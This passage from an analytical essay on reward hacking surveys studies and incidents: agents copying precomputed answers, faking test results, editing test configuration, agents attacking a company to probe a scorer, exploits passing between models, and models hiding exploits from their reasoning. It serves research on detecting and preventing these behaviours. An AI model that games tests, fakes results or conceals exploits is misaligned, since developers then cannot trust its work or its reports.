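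If Fable 5.2 can detect some tests without being told, its cheating rate on those tests will understate how often it cheats elsewhere. A bias towards simple or low-frequency functions should discourage conditional policies such as cheating only when no test is apparent. But the added line is an obvious cue and may just have acted as a reminder to behave. peralice, who spent only a couple of days on the work, calls the results very tentative.

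METR drew a similar lesson from GPT-5.6 Sol. It was partly reassured that the model's misbehaviour was obvious enough to detect. It said that a sharp fall in misbehaviour in later models could worry it more, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

### Short acts, stored answers and long plans

Many documented exploits take only one or two steps. In one of Thaman's tasks, the honest route took about eight tool calls. During a run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. When Thaman removed access to the file, o3 solved the task honestly. A preference for simplicity would favour the exploit in such a case, because it is shorter than the honest route.

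R1-Zero took a similar shortcut in a five-step machine-learning task. It invented plausible test results and submitted an empty file in place of the trained model. Exploits that skip required work or use leaked information together made up 55% of those in the benchmark. Neither kind needs a complicated policy, and both can be much easier than doing the intended task.

Code that special-cases tests, like the table in the sorting example, gets longer with every test. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a programming benchmark in which agents can easily write known test answers into their programs or edit the test files. They found that a language model judged the clear cases very effectively, and that tests hidden from the agent improved detection very little.

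Only one of the 11 models that cheated on Thaman's standard tasks used special-casing as a main exploit. This is what we would expect if models avoid exploits that grow with the number of tests. But the models also had less to gain from special-casing, because Thaman graded many of the tasks on hidden data, which stored answers would not match.

Exploits that involve long plans are rarer in the public record but far more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Many of the agents had tasks that had turned out to be impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

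An operation this long isn't quite a direct counterexample to the claim that training avoids convoluted exploits, because the claim is about the policy that training produces, and even a short policy can lead to a long plan.

If training has stored an exploit as a fixed series of steps, the model should tend to repeat them on other tasks, even where they fit badly. If the model is planning the exploit, it should change the steps when something blocks it, and perhaps return to honest work when that becomes easier. A single incident in one setting can't show which is happening, but experiments that vary the obstacles and the difficulty of the honest task could.

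Developers still want to prevent the harmful behaviour, whether the model stored it or worked it out on the spot. Belrose and Pope would presumably attribute the attack to a collection of habits rather than one general aim. Narrow habits seem a poor explanation for several days of coordinated work on the scorer, but the incident doesn't show that the same agents would pursue scores in other settings.

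### Copying an exploit without training

A model may not have to discover an exploit itself. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train open-weight models with a test program that submissions could manipulate. They then gave several passing programs from these models to other models without this training, as references for new tasks. A stricter test program checked whether the new submissions really worked.

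When the reference programs came from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the exploit in 51.5% of its submissions after seeing three programs and in 84.9% after seeing ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied it in 69% to 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 15% to 18%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. Finding the exploit originally took a training run, but some much stronger models could reproduce it from a few examples. No weights changed, so any bias gradient descent has towards simplicity could not have prevented the copying.

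The longer exploit spread more easily. The Qwen model mostly added a configuration file that changed how test results appeared, while another source model, based on Gemma, mostly used a short command that ended the tests early. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the Gemma model's exploit in only 15% to 19% of submissions. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file looks like ordinary test setup, whereas the command seems unrelated to the task. Familiarity and appearance may therefore matter more than length in whether a model copies an exploit, though the source models also differed in other ways.

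Hu and colleagues also worked out when copying will spread through a chain of models. Suppose a small share $x$ of the passing programs use the exploit, and each model sees $k$ of these programs picked at random. The chance that one of them uses the exploit is about $kx$. Let $\theta_1$ be the probability that a model which sees one such program submits a successful exploit, and $u_0$ the probability that a model which sees none solves the task honestly. The share of exploits among the next set of passing programs is then about

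$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}\,x.$$

With $k=5$ and $\theta_1=0.1$, the exploit's share falls by 37.5% at each step if models solve 80% of tasks honestly, but doubles if they solve only 25%. Hard tasks produce fewer honest solutions to dilute the exploit. In the experiments, exploits by Gemini 3.1 Pro became more common along chains of hard tasks, even after the original source was gone.

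GPT-5.5's low rate of cheating shows that seeing a working exploit need not make a model cheat, but that rate depended on the situation. When models could try again after failing a test, GPT-5.5 cheated in 14.5% of the cases where its first attempt had failed if it had seen three of the Qwen model's programs, and in 24.9% if it had seen ten. The exploit was no simpler in these cases, but the model had been told that its honest attempt had failed.

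### What incident reports leave out

Collections of incidents can show what kinds of exploit occur, but rarely how often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving AI agents, mostly from public posts by users. A language model labelled 217 of them, or 6.0%, as reward hacking. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents reward hack, because the 217 reports could come from a few thousand uses or from hundreds of millions.

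People post about agents that tamper with tests, but seldom about agents that fix bugs. Reports about training are selected in the same way. If developers did 100 training runs with a loophole and ten produced exploits, a collection of failures would include only those ten. Khalifa and colleagues reported results for all eight of their unprepared models, including the six that never learned to cheat and so would never appear in a list of incidents.

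Missed exploits bias the record in the opposite direction, so incident reports probably exaggerate the proportion of exploits that are long and dramatic. A long attack on another company attracts investigators and journalists, while a program with a few stored answers may look like an ordinary solution. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal these less conspicuous exploits either. Among the exploit runs where Thaman could read the model's reasoning, 28% contained no explicit rationale for the exploit. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the trained Llama and Gemma models hid or disguised nearly all of their exploits.

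Developers also choose which models to release and which problems to fix beforehand. A model that cheats constantly may go back for more training, so the public never tests it in that state. If the released version cheats in 1% of runs, that rate is weak evidence of how readily the model learned exploits in the original training run. The low rate could result from well-guarded training tasks, penalties for cheating, luck in what the model sampled, or a real bias against the exploits.

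Investigators need access to the training history to tell these causes apart. According to The Decoder, METR has urged AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced them. Investigators could use saved versions of a model from different stages of training to find out when an exploit first appeared and whether it had earned reward. They could then repeat part of the training with the loophole closed.
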